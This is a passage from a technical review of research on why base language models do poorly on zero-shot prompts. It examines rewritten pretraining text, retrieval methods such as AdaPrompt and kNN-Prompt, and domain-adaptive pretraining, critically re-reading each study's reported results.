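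| Share of rewritten text | ARC-Easy | PIQA | HellaSwag | All nine tests | All nine, with selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.8 | 64.7 | 29.6 | 40.2 | 41.4 |
| 50% | 51.9 | 64.5 | 29.9 | 41.3 | 42.0 |
| 100% | 54.0 | 63.7 | 30.1 | 41.2 | 42.0 |

Accuracy on ARC-Easy rose steadily with the share of rewritten text, by 6.2 points in all. The format explanation predicts this gain, since ARC-Easy prompts consist of a question followed by a slot for the answer. But accuracy on PIQA, which has the same kind of prompt, fell by a point. Accuracy on HellaSwag, which asks for a continuation, improved slightly.

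Subject matter could explain the rise on ARC-Easy at least as well. According to Fan and colleagues, FinePhrase consists of rewritten documents from FineWeb-Edu, while the unrewritten documents they used came from a different selection of FineWeb. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, FineWeb-Edu was the best corpus for ARC-Easy without any rewriting. Fan and colleagues ran each mixture only once, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

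Selection raised the average at every mixing rate, by 1.2 points without rewritten text and about 0.75 with it, so it provides some benefit that rewriting doesn't. The target tasks used to guide selection included ARC-Easy, PIQA and HellaSwag with their correct answers, which makes those results zero-shot in a weaker sense than usual. Selection also requires processing twice as much text, and in Fan and colleagues' main experiments, ordinary training did better when both methods could read the same number of tokens.

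### Memorised facts that questions can't reach

With real web pages, it is hard to know whether a model learned a fact from the corpus or from the rewriting. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, avoided this problem by inventing all the facts. They generated biographies of 100,000 fictional people, with details such as birth date, university and employer, and trained small networks on them from scratch. They then fine-tuned the networks on questions about half of the people and tested them on the same kinds of questions about the other half.

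A network trained on one biography per person could reproduce the biographies word for word but answered only about 10% of the test questions correctly. A network trained on five biographies per person, with different wording and sentence order, answered about 97% correctly. Both sets of biographies contained the same facts, none of which came from another model, and the text was equally clean.

An unfamiliar question format can't be the whole reason for this failure, because the network had already been trained on the same kinds of questions about tens of thousands of other people. Allen-Zhu and Li examined the network's internal vectors, and their results suggest that the problem lay in how it had stored the facts. A network trained on varied biographies of each person could retrieve an attribute from the name alone, but one trained on a single version often also needed the preceding sentences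 of the biography, which a question doesn't supply.

Adding questions to the pretraining text also helped. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the biographies with questions and answers about half of the people from the start, the network correctly answered more than 80% of the questions about the other half. Training on questions about some people therefore changed how the network stored facts about others. Adding the same kind of questions only after pretraining did little good.

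Varied wording is therefore another possible explanation for the gains from rewriting. A mix of C4 and its rewritten version states many facts in two ways, which may be why Pieler and colleagues found that training on the mix worked better than training on either text alone. Varied wording would also explain why tutorials helped nearly as much as questions in Niklaus and colleagues' tests.

How well the result applies to real corpora depends on how often they restate a fact in different words. The web describes famous people in thousands of different ways, so a model should be able to answer questions about them without any rewriting of the training text. The problem should be worst for facts that appear on a single page, or on many copies of the same page. Changing the prompt may not help with those facts, because even a question in familiar wording lacks the surrounding text that the model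 needs to recall the answer.

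## Retrieving similar text, for further training or at answer time

Training models from scratch on better-matched text takes a lot of compute. An approach that takes less is to keep the existing model and search a large corpus for text that resembles the prompt or the input. One can then train the model further on the retrieved passages, mix the words that follow them into its predictions, or paste them into the prompt.

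Two retrieval methods from 2022, AdaPrompt and kNN-Prompt, raised average zero-shot accuracy by 10 and 13 points respectively. About half of AdaPrompt's gain and four fifths of kNN-Prompt's can be achieved without retrieval, by adding label words and improving the scoring. Later methods that paste retrieved pages into the prompt gain more from retrieval itself, but mostly because the pages supply knowledge.

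### From one review to a training set

AdaPrompt is for cases where someone has the inputs but no labels. For the earlier review, "It's a charming journey.", Chen and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Add the template "In summary, this movie is [gap]." and keep the 20 words that RoBERTa-large considers most probable in the gap, such as "great".
2. Put each word in the gap to make 20 complete texts, such as "It's a charming journey. In summary, this movie is great."
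3. Use each text as a query in a keyword search over the sentences of RoBERTa's own pretraining data, and keep the 100 best matches.
4. Do the same for every other review in the test set and remove duplicates.
5. Train RoBERTa further on the remaining sentences, with the same masked-word objective as in pretraining.

Chen and colleagues retrieved 205,000 texts for the 872 test sentences of SST-2. For DBPedia's 70,000 test items, they kept one word per input and 50 matches per query, but still retrieved 1.3 million texts. They evaluated the model after 500 training steps of 96 texts each, so it was probably trained on only about 48,000 of them. The retrieved sentences have no labels, unlike the examples that van de Kar and colleagues mined.

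AdaPrompt also adds label words. It collects the words that RoBERTa most often predicts in the gap across the test set. A second RoBERTa model, trained on human-labelled sentence pairs to predict whether one sentence implies another, then compares sentences such as "This movie is amazing" and "This movie is good". If the model gives a probability above 0.4 that either sentence implies the other, "amazing" becomes a label word for positive. The score of a class is the average probability of its label words. Choosing label words this way needs labelled data from another task, but no labels for the task itself.

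### What produced AdaPrompt's ten points

Average accuracy over five tasks rose from 61.71% to 71.80%. Chen and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over several templates per task.

| Method | SST-2 | Yelp | AG News | DBPedia | TREC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 64.56 | 72.63 | 69.52 | 56.32 | 45.50 | 61.71 |
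| Further training only | 71.07 | 71.04 | 72.16 | 65.90 | 45.40 | 65.11 |
| New label words only | 72.16 | 75.72 | 75.70 | 50.95 | 58.70 | 66.65 |
| Both, with raw inputs as queries | 71.22 | 74.85 | 75.12 | 70.40 | 58.60 | 70.04 |
| Both, with filled prompts as queries | 75.92 | 75.09 | 76.55 | 70.95 | 60.50 | 71.80 |

In the paper's table, the new label words alone add 4.94 points and the further training alone adds 3.40. The paper's text gives these gains as 5.89 and 5.31 points instead.

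On TREC, the task that Chen and colleagues used to introduce the mismatch problem, further training on retrieved text made no difference, but new label words alone raised accuracy by 13 points. This is strong evidence that the original six label words were a bigger problem than the rare phrase "Can you tell me the". The result also agrees with the gain that Holtzman and colleagues got on TREC from PMI scoring, which corrects for how probable each answer is without the input.

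The search may have found nothing useful for TREC because the corpus contains so few prompts of that kind, which would be consistent with the mismatch hypothesis. That would also limit what the method can do, because searching RoBERTa's own pretraining data can only make text the model has already seen a larger share of its training.

Most of the benefit of further training comes from DBPedia. With the new label words, further training adds 20 points there but an average of only 1.4 points on the other four tasks, and it slightly lowers accuracy on one of them, Yelp. The large gain on DBPedia is surprising because its texts come from Wikipedia, which RoBERTa had already seen. Without further training, the new label words lowered DBPedia accuracy by 5 points, perhaps because a word the model rarely predicts reduces the average for its class. Further training may have helped mainly by making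 those words more probable.

Comparing the last two rows tests whether the retrieved text needs to resemble the prompt. Including the filled prompt in the query adds 1.76 points on average, and over half of that comes from SST-2. The 1.9-point improvement on TREC could easily be chance with 500 questions. Filled prompts also contain words predicted by RoBERTa, such as "great", with up to 20 for each input. Searching for opinion words may find better training text for sentiment whatever the template.

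Choosing a good template mattered more than any of this. The standard deviation across templates was as high as 17.6 points. On SST-2, the best template scored 88.99% with ordinary prompting and 91.28% with AdaPrompt, a gain of only 2.3 points for someone who already had that template. AdaPrompt didn't reduce the spread between templates either. The standard deviation rose from 16.8 to 17.4 points on SST-2 and from 0.5 to 8.8 on DBPedia. If the bad templates did badly because their wording was unfamiliar, training on prompt-like text should have brought them closer to the good ones. However, the queries used only one template per task, so the others may have benefited less.

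The choice of extra label words also greatly affected accuracy. When Chen and colleagues took them from lists of related words instead of from the entailment model, average accuracy was 60.54%, slightly worse than with ordinary prompts. Accuracy fell to 24.00% on TREC but rose to 74.85% on DBPedia. No single source of label words was best for every task, and it is hard to choose one without labelled examples.

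AdaPrompt needs a batch of unlabelled inputs from the task, which ordinary zero-shot prompting doesn't. Chen and colleagues used the test inputs themselves, so they also tested the adapted model on inputs that hadn't been used in the search. On these inputs, taken from the training sets of SST-2 and DBPedia, AdaPrompt improved accuracy by 8.2 and 14.5 points, compared with 11.4 and 14.6 on the original test sets. The gains therefore extend to new inputs from the same task, but the experiment doesn't show whether they extend to a different task.

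In Chen and colleagues' experiments, RoBERTa trained with ordinary prompts on ten labelled examples per task outperformed zero-shot AdaPrompt, averaging 76.51% compared with 71.80%. Starting from the AdaPrompt model raised the ten-example average to 82.60%, but with 100 examples its advantage over ordinary RoBERTa was only half a point.

### Looking up the next word

A second approach leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Generalization through Memorization* (2019) introduced the nearest-neighbour language model, or kNN-LM, which looks up stored examples each time it predicts a word. *kNN-Prompt* (Shi, Michael and colleagues, 2022) adapted it to zero-shot tasks.

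They first run the model over a corpus. At every position, they store the vector that represents the text so far, together with the next word. These pairs form a datastore. For the sentence "It was awful", for instance, one pair consists of the vector for "It was" and the word "awful".

To fill a gap after a prompt $c$, the system finds the 1,024 stored vectors closest to the prompt's vector. If entry $i$ has next word $w_i$ and squared distance $d_i$, the neighbours give word $v$ the probability

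$$P_{\text{kNN}}(v \mid c) \propto \sum_{i:\,w_i = v} e^{-d_i/t}$$

so closer entries count for more. The temperature $t$ controls how much more. The final prediction mixes this with the model's own:

$$P(v \mid c) = (1-\lambda)\,P_{\text{LM}}(v \mid c) + \lambda\,P_{\text{kNN}}(v \mid c)$$

Shi and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.3. Suppose the prompt is an unfavourable film review followed by "It was", and the two sources give these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

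| Word | Model | Neighbours | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.020 | 0 | 0.014 |
| excellent | 0.010 | 0.07 | 0.028 |
| terrible | 0.010 | 0 | 0.007 |
| awful | 0.006 | 0.20 | 0.064 |
| silly | 0.002 | 0.53 | 0.160 |

If the only label words are "great" and "terrible", the answer is still positive, even though most of the neighbours are negative. Neither word occurs among the neighbours, so the mixture scales both probabilities down by the same factor. If "excellent" also counts as positive and "awful" and "silly" as negative, the totals are about 0.04 for positive and 0.23 for negative, and the answer changes to negative.

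In Shi and colleagues' tests, a label word received any probability from the neighbours only 45.8% of the time. They therefore used word vectors and a database of synonyms to add similar words automatically, which raised the figure to 78%. They also scored the answers with PMI. The table shows average accuracy in percent for GPT-2 Large, a next-word model with 774 million parameters, on nine tasks covering sentiment, topic, political partisanship and inference.

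| Label words and scoring | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| One word per class | 56.2 | 56.6 |
| Extra label words | 63.4 | 66.5 |
| PMI | 65.0 | 64.2 |
| Extra label words and PMI | 67.1 | 69.6 |

Extra label words and PMI, without retrieval, account for 10.9 points of the 13.4-point rise in accuracy from 56.2% to 69.6%. Retrieval adds 0.4 points by itself and 2.5 on top of the other two, but slightly lowers accuracy when combined with PMI alone. On one set of film reviews, putting four solved examples in the prompt again did as much as the full method, raising the plain model's accuracy from 54.6% to the 78.2% that kNN-Prompt reached without examples.

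Retrieval can supply information that has little to do with the prompt's wording. Using the template "The text topic is about", GPT-2 alone assigned a news item headed "Too few games could set back PSP launch" to sport. The retrieved neighbours included passages about computer games and Sony, followed by the words "software" and "hardware". Combining them with GPT-2's prediction, under the same template, changed the label to technology. The neighbours showed what kind of games the article was about, so retrieval here remedied a mismatch in subject rather than phrasing.

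The datastore's subject matter made a large difference. The main datastore held 465 million tokens of Wikipedia, news, film reviews and Amazon reviews. For customer reviews, a datastore of just 6 million tokens of Amazon reviews gave better results, even though the main one included 19 million tokens from the same source. Presumably unrelated text was retrieved in place of useful neighbours. Unlabelled training text from the task itself worked better still for the same number of tokens.

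Shi and colleagues also compared kNN-Prompt with domain-adaptive pretraining, which trains the model further on raw text from one field. kNN-Prompt scored 84.3% on customer reviews, 78.2% on film reviews and 60.0% on partisan news, compared with 84.1%, 77.8% and 61.1% for domain-adaptive pretraining. They conclude that retrieval performs about as well without further training.

That conclusion is shaky. The kNN-Prompt scores supposedly come from datastores specific to each field, but all three are identical to the scores from the main datastore. Shi and colleagues also report that field-specific text always did better than the main datastore, so one set of numbers is probably wrong. The table also lists the further-trained model as using only PMI. If that model lacked the extra label words, the comparison favours kNN-Prompt.

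### The lookup method on other models

Two later studies tested retrieval on the same nine tasks, and neither found that it improved accuracy much. In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) used three newer models with seven or eight billion parameters and a similar datastore of 610 million tokens. They applied PMI throughout and extra label words where they could. When their results are averaged over the nine tasks, retrieval changes accuracy by about +0.5 points for Llama 2, 0 for Llama 3 and −0.4 for Mistral.

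Geng and colleagues describe these results as an improvement and report that retrieval beat the plain model on eight of the nine tasks. But they tested three models with two datastores each, and retrieval often helped on a task in some of these combinations and hurt in others. The second datastore consisted of mathematics textbooks, yet its largest gain for Llama 2 was on film reviews. When they examined an example, the retrieved passages were unrelated to the review and had helped by coincidence. With six combinations per task, some gains would appear by chance even if retrieval didn't help.

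*Memory Decoder* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-2 XL using PMI, with and without lookup in a datastore built from Wikipedia. The lookup lowered the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 14.39 to 11.30 but did not improve its average score on these tasks, most of which involve reviews or news. The average was 67.45% without the lookup and 67.24% with it.

Cao and colleagues' own method replaces the datastore with a small network that learns to imitate the neighbours' probabilities. Its accuracy averaged 69.79% across nine tasks, a gain of 2.3 points. Most of that gain came from CB, an inference task on which accuracy rose from 41.07% to 57.14%. These percentages fit a test set of 56 questions, so the gain on CB amounts to nine more correct answers. The average gain on the other eight tasks was 0.6 points. Cao and colleagues also used labelled validation examples to choose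 how much weight to give the network on each task, so the results aren't strictly zero-shot.

The method works poorly on tasks other than classification. With the general datastore, Llama 2's score fell from 41.8% to 38.3% on ARC-Challenge and from 14.8% to 12.1% on GSM8K, where the prompt included eight solved examples. Most other changes on knowledge and reasoning tests were under a point, but more were losses than gains. When asked for the largest supermarket chain in the UK, a model correctly answered Tesco without retrieval but answered Asda with it. One of the retrieved neighbours was a news story in which "Asda" came right after "Supermarket giant", so the lookup had found a word that fit the phrase but didn't answer the question.

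Geng and colleagues then simulated a perfect search by putting the test questions and their answers in the datastore. Llama 3's accuracy on the science questions of OpenBookQA rose from 55.8% to 95.6%. On Natural Questions, which requires written answers to real search queries, its score rose only from 23.6% to 46.4%. Better search would help, but a method that adjusts one word at a time can still fail when the right answer is among the neighbours it retrieves.

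Retrieval seems to help with grammar when the words are rare. Liu and Kim (2026), in *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, gave GPT-2 XL pairs of sentences and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to the grammatical one. For relative clauses, retrieval raised accuracy from 41% to 70% with rare words and from 89% to 95% with common ones. On two other constructions, it helped with rare words but made almost no difference with common ones.

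Stored sentences with the same grammatical structure produced most of the benefit. Liu and Kim found that a random selection that included such sentences worked better than a selection of similar sentences that excluded them. Similarity in meaning alone mostly didn't help and sometimes did harm. This may be relevant to AdaPrompt, whose keyword search ignores structure. A search that also considered structure might find text that resembles a template more usefully, but Liu and Kim tested only grammatical judgements, so their result doesn't show that this would improve classification.

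### Training on the neighbours of each input

AdaPrompt trains one model for a whole task, whereas Hardt and Sun (2023) adapt the model separately to each test text in *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models*. They search the Pile for the 50 texts whose vectors are closest to the test text's vector and train the model on each in turn, starting with the nearest. They then measure how well the model predicts the test text and reset its weights before moving to the next test text.

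Further training on retrieved neighbours cut the smallest GPT-2 model's bits per byte (its loss in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes) by about 20% across the Pile and by more than 60% on computer code. With GPT-2 Large, this training worked better than pasting the neighbours into the prompt or using a simplified version of the kNN-LM lookup.

The gains were much smaller for a model that had already trained on the Pile. In *Reproducibility Report*, Zhou, Lindqvist and Li (2025) repeated part of the experiment with 20 neighbours. The table gives bits per byte after the extra training as a percentage of the value before it, so lower is better and anything above 100 means the model got worse.

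| Model | Pretrained on the Pile? | European Parliament | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 117 million parameters | No | 68 | 51 | 75 |
| GPT-2 Large, 774 million | No | 65 | 27 | 72 |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion | Yes | 113 | 73 | 101 |

GPT-Neo had already been trained on the retrieved texts, and they improved its predictions only on code, perhaps because public repositories contain many near-copies of the same files. AdaPrompt also retrieves text from its model's pretraining data, in this case RoBERTa's. The GPT-Neo result makes it less likely that AdaPrompt's gains come from repeating text used in pretraining, although RoBERTa is a different kind of model and was trained on far more retrieved text.

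Neither study measured accuracy on a task. Cao and colleagues' results with the lookup show that a model can become much better at predicting text without classifying any better, so a fall in bits per byte is weak evidence of better zero-shot performance. More recent work hasn't supplied these measurements. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) updates base models at answer time to help them with very long inputs, but it doesn't retrieve other text, and it uses general benchmarks only to check that the updates do no harm.

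The method is also slow. Zhou and colleagues needed about 93 seconds per test text for GPT-Neo on the mathematics set. That delay would be hard to justify for sorting reviews, since AdaPrompt trains its model only once per task.

### Putting the retrieved text in the prompt

The best evidence that retrieval helps beyond classification comes from experiments that add the retrieved text to the prompt. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) pretrained five models on public web, science and mathematics corpora. They then added documents from the same corpora to the prompt when each model answered questions. A small embedding model found 100 candidate documents per question, and another model reordered them by relevance. The table shows the results on MMLU, the set of exam questions in 57 subjects.

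| Parameters | Alone (%) | With retrieval (%) | Equivalent increase in pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 billion | 48.7 | 60.6 | 5.3× |
| 12.6 billion | 60.2 | 69.4 | 7.2× |
| 23.3 billion | 66.2 | 74.1 | 4.7× |
| 36.8 billion | 71.1 | 77.8 | 4.2× |
| 77.8 billion | 76.3 | 81.9 | 2.9× |

Fang and colleagues calculated the last column by fitting a curve to the scores of the models without retrieval and using it to estimate how much compute those models would need to match each score with retrieval. On average, the models would need about five times as much compute, but the benefit of retrieval was smallest for the largest model and may be smaller still for the strongest models of 2026.

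The smaller models had trained on only part of the full corpora, so Fang and colleagues gave the smallest model access to exactly the text it had trained on. It scored 58.6%, only 2 points lower than with the full corpora and 10 points higher than without retrieval. So a model can train on text and still be unable to use it when a question calls for it. This supports the broader idea behind the mismatch hypothesis, that base models perform below what their pretraining text makes possible.

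This is weaker evidence for the claim about prompt wording, because the retrieved documents match the subject of the question and the exam format stays the same. The documents probably supply facts or worked methods the model had failed to learn, although some may also contain exam-style questions that show it how to answer.

Leaked questions are another possible explanation. Fang and colleagues found 14.1% of the MMLU questions in their corpora, and 32.0% of those in MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Removing every document that shared a long enough string with a question made little difference to the gain on MMLU, and reduced the gain on MATH-500 but left a substantial improvement. Spiesberger and colleagues showed that such filters miss most reworded duplicates, so part of the remaining gain could still come from leaks.

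Fang and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which reasoned in writing before it answered. Retrieval raised its score from 71.6% to 77.7% on MMLU, from 48.7% to 56.8% on MATH-500 and from 30.6% to 34.8% on GPQA, the very hard science questions. On SimpleQA, which tests short factual answers, the score rose from 1.5% to 74.0%. The method therefore also works for written answers and, to a lesser extent, for reasoning. It helps most when a document states the answer, as Wikipedia does for over 70% of the SimpleQA questions.

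A corpus that is better for pretraining isn't necessarily better for retrieval. In earlier work by other researchers, models with eight billion parameters scored 53.4% on MMLU after training on DCLM and 42.9% after training on FineWeb-Edu. But Llama 3.1 scored 76.4% when it retrieved from DCLM and 76.6% when it retrieved from FineWeb-Edu. A retrieved page only has to contain something useful for the question, whereas a model also has to learn how to answer from its pretraining text. Perhaps FineWeb-Edu is less suitable for learning to answer multiple-choice exam questions.

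Teaching a model to rely on retrieved text doesn't guarantee better answers either. *Search From the Start* (2026) describes models whose pretraining text included summaries of search results. Their perplexity fell slightly when they could use live search, but they did no better at answering questions with a different search system.

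## Further training on a field's raw text

Domain-adaptive pretraining trains the model further on a large amount of raw text from a whole field, such as medical papers or court opinions, whereas retrieval selects text that resembles a particular prompt or input. If unfamiliar subject matter were the main cause of poor zero-shot performance, this further training should raise prompted scores a good deal.

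Further training on a field's raw text usually helps models that developers then fine-tune on labelled examples. It improves prompted scores less reliably, and in some studies it lowers them. Much of the loss seems to come from the form of the model's answers, and mixing in general text or instructions prevents much of it.

### Gains after fine-tuning

Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) introduced this method as "domain-adaptive pretraining" in *Don't Stop Pretraining*. They trained RoBERTa-base for another 12,500 steps on biomedical papers, computer science papers, news or Amazon reviews, with 2 to 8 billion tokens per field. They then added a new output layer to each model and fine-tuned the model on two classification tasks from its field.

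Further training on text from each task's field raised the average score over the eight tasks from 81.3 to 84.0. In a control, models trained further on text from the wrong field, such as reviews for the biomedical tasks, averaged 80.1 after fine-tuning, so the improvement depended on the subject of the text and not just on the extra training. Gains also tended to be larger in biomedicine and computer science, whose vocabularies overlap least with RoBERTa's pretraining sources. However, more than half of the total gain came from one task with only 139 test items, which involves classifying why one paper cites another.

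The extra training evidently reduced some domain mismatch in RoBERTa, but these results have little bearing on how well the model responds to prompts. Each task came with at least 515 labelled examples, and fine-tuning replaced the word-prediction layer that a cloze prompt relies on, so the experiment wouldn't have detected whether the extra training had made the model worse at filling gaps.

Gururangan and colleagues also tried training on only the task's own unlabelled text, which raised scores on all eight tasks. The benefit didn't carry over to other tasks in the same field. RoBERTa scored 81.9 on a task about chemicals and proteins, 82.6 after further training on that task's text, and 80.4 after further training on the text of another biomedical task. AdaPrompt also trains on text chosen for one task, so its gains may not carry over to other tasks either.

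### Prompted scores after reading raw text

In *Adapting Large Language Models to Domains via Reading Comprehension*, Cheng, Huang and Wei (2023) measured both prompted and fine-tuned scores for the same models. They trained LLaMA-7B, a base next-word model, further on biomedical abstracts, financial news or American court opinions. Based on the settings they list, each run covered about 0.66 billion tokens, which is about an eighth of the biomedical corpus and 4% of the legal one.

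After further training on raw text, fine-tuned scores rose in all three fields, from 64.2 to 66.5 in biomedicine, from 79.9 to 80.9 in finance and from 42.0 to 45.4 in law. Prompted scores fell from 44.2 to 41.7 in biomedicine and from 58.6 to 57.6 in finance, but rose from 34.2 to 35.0 in law. Cheng and colleagues write that raw text "drastically" hurts prompting ability, but that word is much too strong for average drops of 2.5 and 1.0 points and a gain of 0.8.

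Nearly all of the drop in the finance average came from one sentiment task, and most of the rise in the law average came from a task about unfair terms of service. The paper's tables give no margins of error, so the changes in finance and law could be noise. The direction of the change in law also depended on the model. GPT-J-6B's score fell from 35.9 to 35.0 after training on court opinions, which were already in its pretraining corpus, the Pile. The biomedical drop looks more reliable, because LLaMA-13B's score also fell, from 48.6 to 44.7.

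Only five of the 13 tasks were zero-shot, while the rest had 4 to 20 solved examples in the prompt. Scores fell on three of the five and rose slightly on the other two. The largest drop was on PubMedQA, from 59.6% to 52.6%, a little below the score for always answering "yes". PubMedQA's questions are about the same kind of abstract that the model had just been trained on, so the subject matter should have become more familiar.

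Cheng and colleagues' zero-shot results on general tests suggest what went wrong. The table shows LLaMA-7B's accuracy in percent before and after training on each field's raw text.

| Test | Original | Biomedical text | Financial text | Legal text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 30.7 | 9.4 | 23.1 | 18.8 |
| BoolQ | 55.7 | 42.6 | 53.4 | 51.0 |
| PIQA | 71.7 | 70.9 | 71.6 | 71.9 |
| HellaSwag | 71.8 | 71.8 | 72.5 | 72.0 |
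| ARC-Easy | 58.5 | 59.2 | 59.4 | 60.0 |

"Drastically" fairly describes the first two rows, at least for biomedical text. RTE and BoolQ require answers such as "yes" or "no", whereas the other three tests compare the full text of the options, and their scores hardly changed. The model apparently kept its knowledge but became worse at choosing between label words. Always answering "no" on BoolQ would score about 38%, so the fall to 42.6% could just mean that the model had become biased towards "no". Correcting for label-word bias, as Zhao and colleagues did with GPT-3, might recover some of the loss.

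A further test supports this reading. To check whether the model had gained knowledge, Cheng and colleagues used only medical exam items that were not worded as questions or instructions, so that the answer could follow as a continuation of the text. On this test, which was also zero-shot but closer in format to ordinary prose, the score rose slightly, from 36.5 to 36.9.

That rise is too small to show that the model learned much medicine. The fine-tuning results are also weaker than they look, because most of the biomedical gain came from one task, recognizing medical questions with the same meaning, and all of the legal gain came from sorting Supreme Court opinions by subject.

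### Counting questions in the corpus

Cheng and colleagues suggest that further training on one field's text makes a model perform worse on prompts because the text contains too few varied pairs of inputs and outputs. To test this, they searched each corpus for questions that begin with a word such as "what" or "how" and are followed by another sentence. They found 490.26 tokens of such text per million in a general web corpus, compared with 236.8 in the financial news, 22.5 in the biomedical abstracts and 0.8 in the court opinions.

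A shortage of questions does not seem to explain the damage. LLaMA-7B's prompted average rose in law and fell most in biomedicine, even though the legal corpus had the least matching text. A run of 0.66 billion tokens would have included only about 500 tokens of such text from the legal corpus, compared with about 15,000 from the biomedical one.

The prompted tasks differ between fields, so the general tests allow a fairer comparison. Biomedical text did by far the most harm on RTE and BoolQ, even though it contains about 28 times as many question-answer tokens as legal text. Legal text did more harm than financial text on both tests, which is the order expected from the counts.

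The count is also a poor measure of the proposed cause. It leaves out questions that begin with "is" or "does", the kind BoolQ asks. A court opinion may state a question indirectly and spend several pages answering it. Narrow text may still harm prompting, but these counts are weak evidence for that.

### Adding exercises to each document

The remedy that Cheng and colleagues propose is to turn each document into a reading-comprehension lesson. They adapted van de Kar and colleagues' mining method as follows:

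1. Keep up to 1,800 tokens of the document.
2. Search it for sentences that fit set patterns. Two sentences joined by "Therefore" become an exercise on whether the first implies the second, and a title becomes the answer to a request for a summary.
3. Write each exercise with one of several templates, sometimes swapping the question and the answer.
4. Append the exercises to the document, about two on average.
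5. Mix these documents with general instructions and responses from public collections.

The exercises can be as noisy as van de Kar and colleagues' examples. In one, the first sentence says that patients with a throat cancer are getting younger, and the second says that someone investigated the cancer in patients aged 30 or under. The exercise's answer is "Yes", the first implies the second, although it doesn't.

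The table shows average prompted scores for LLaMA-7B after different kinds of further training.

| Further training | Biomedicine | Finance | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2 | 58.6 | 34.2 |
| Raw text | 41.7 | 57.6 | 35.0 |
| Documents with exercises | 44.3 | 60.0 | 37.0 |
| General instructions only | 43.3 | 62.2 | 37.8 |
| Raw text and instructions | 44.8 | 61.7 | 34.7 |
| Documents with exercises and instructions | 47.3 | 63.4 | 38.5 |

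Adding exercises to the documents raised the score by 2.0 to 2.6 points without instructions and by 1.7 to 3.8 points with them. Each comparison uses the same source documents, so these gains are good evidence that practice with questions helps. Maini and colleagues found the same effect when they rewrote general web pages as questions and answers.

Knowledge of the field contributed less. In finance and law, general instructions alone achieved about three quarters or more of the full method's gain. Adding the field's text to the instructions helped much only in biomedicine, where it raised the score by 4.0 points. Even there, the full method lowered the score on questions from the American medical licensing exam from 34.5 to 33.1.

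The method also improved other models. In biomedicine, it raised the average score from 48.6 to 54.2 for LLaMA-13B and from 46.2 to 50.9 for the instruction-tuned LLaMA-2-Chat-7B. Most of LLaMA-13B's gain came from the medical question-matching task.

*TransformLLM* (Arbel, Refael and Lindenbaum, 2024) used language models to write exercises for legal text, and mixed in about as much general material, including instructions, conversations and code. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 56.3% to 77.8% on choosing the right holding for a court case, but only from 41.2% to 42.7% on MMLU's professional law questions. The study didn't train a model on the raw legal text for comparison, so the source of the large gain is unclear.

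### Medical models against their base models

Developers have released many medical models with claims of better performance. In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) compared seven medical language models with the models they were built from. For zero-shot tests, they used labelled validation questions to choose the best of up to 11 prompt formats for each model separately. They counted a win only if the difference in accuracy was statistically significant.

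The medical model won 9.4% of zero-shot comparisons. This rose to 70.5% when Jeong and colleagues chose the prompt to suit the medical model, used it for both models and counted any lead as a win. The increase overstates the effect of prompt choice, because counting any lead as a win removes ties, so two equally good models would each win about half the time.

The comparison is cleaner for Clinical-Camel-70B, which was tested with three solved examples in the prompt and significance tests throughout. It won 54.5% of its comparisons with its base model and lost none when both used the prompt chosen for Clinical-Camel, but it won none and lost 36.4% when each model used its own prompt. For one of the tests, the two prompts differed mainly in the punctuation around "Question" and "Answer". A developer who tunes the prompt for a new model and reuses it for the old one can therefore make domain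 training appear to help when it doesn't.

*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) extended the study to ten medical models. On zero-shot questions of medical knowledge, the medical models won 9.0% of comparisons, tied 56.2% and lost 34.8%. When the models could output only the option letters, losses fell to 14.6% and wins rose to 16.9%. Much of the medical models' disadvantage therefore came from failing to give an acceptable answer, which fits Cheng and colleagues' results. BioMedGPT-LM-7B lost on every clinical-note test when it could write freely, often because it refused to answer or wrote something irrelevant. It won half of those tests when it could output only the option letters.

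Clinical-Camel-70B and Med42-v1-70B did much better on zero-shot questions about clinical notes, winning 87.5% and 75.0% of these comparisons and losing none. Both were trained from Llama 2 70B, a base model, on data that included conversations or medical questions with answers. On the three clinical-note tests that Jeong and colleagues also ran with solved examples, Clinical-Camel lost two and tied one. Its zero-shot lead therefore probably came from a better ability to respond to questions rather than from more medical knowledge.

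The results were again more favourable with fine-tuning. The medical models never did significantly worse than their base models on medical-knowledge questions, and they scored 1.6 points higher on average. On clinical notes, 90.7% of the comparisons were ties. Jeong and colleagues suggest that the base models may have already been trained on much of the same material, since most of the medical training text came from PubMed, which common pretraining corpora also include. If so, there was little domain mismatch for further training to reduce.

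### Keeping general text in the mix

The best-controlled evidence on how narrow training text harms prompting comes from adapting models to a new language. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) trained several base models further on Basque, either alone or with 20% English. They then tested the models on Basque exam questions and on pattern puzzles made only of numbers and letters, such as finding the largest number in a list. The table shows accuracy in percent.

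| Model | Basque questions: original | Basque only | With English | Puzzles: original | Basque only | With English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 27.4 | 28.9 | 34.1 | 44.7 | 20.1 | 43.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 29.5 | 35.2 | 42.5 | 49.2 | 29.4 | 47.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.2 | 46.0 | 49.4 | 51.9 | 43.6 | 50.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3 | 54.8 | 55.8 | 41.3 | 41.2 | 42.0 |

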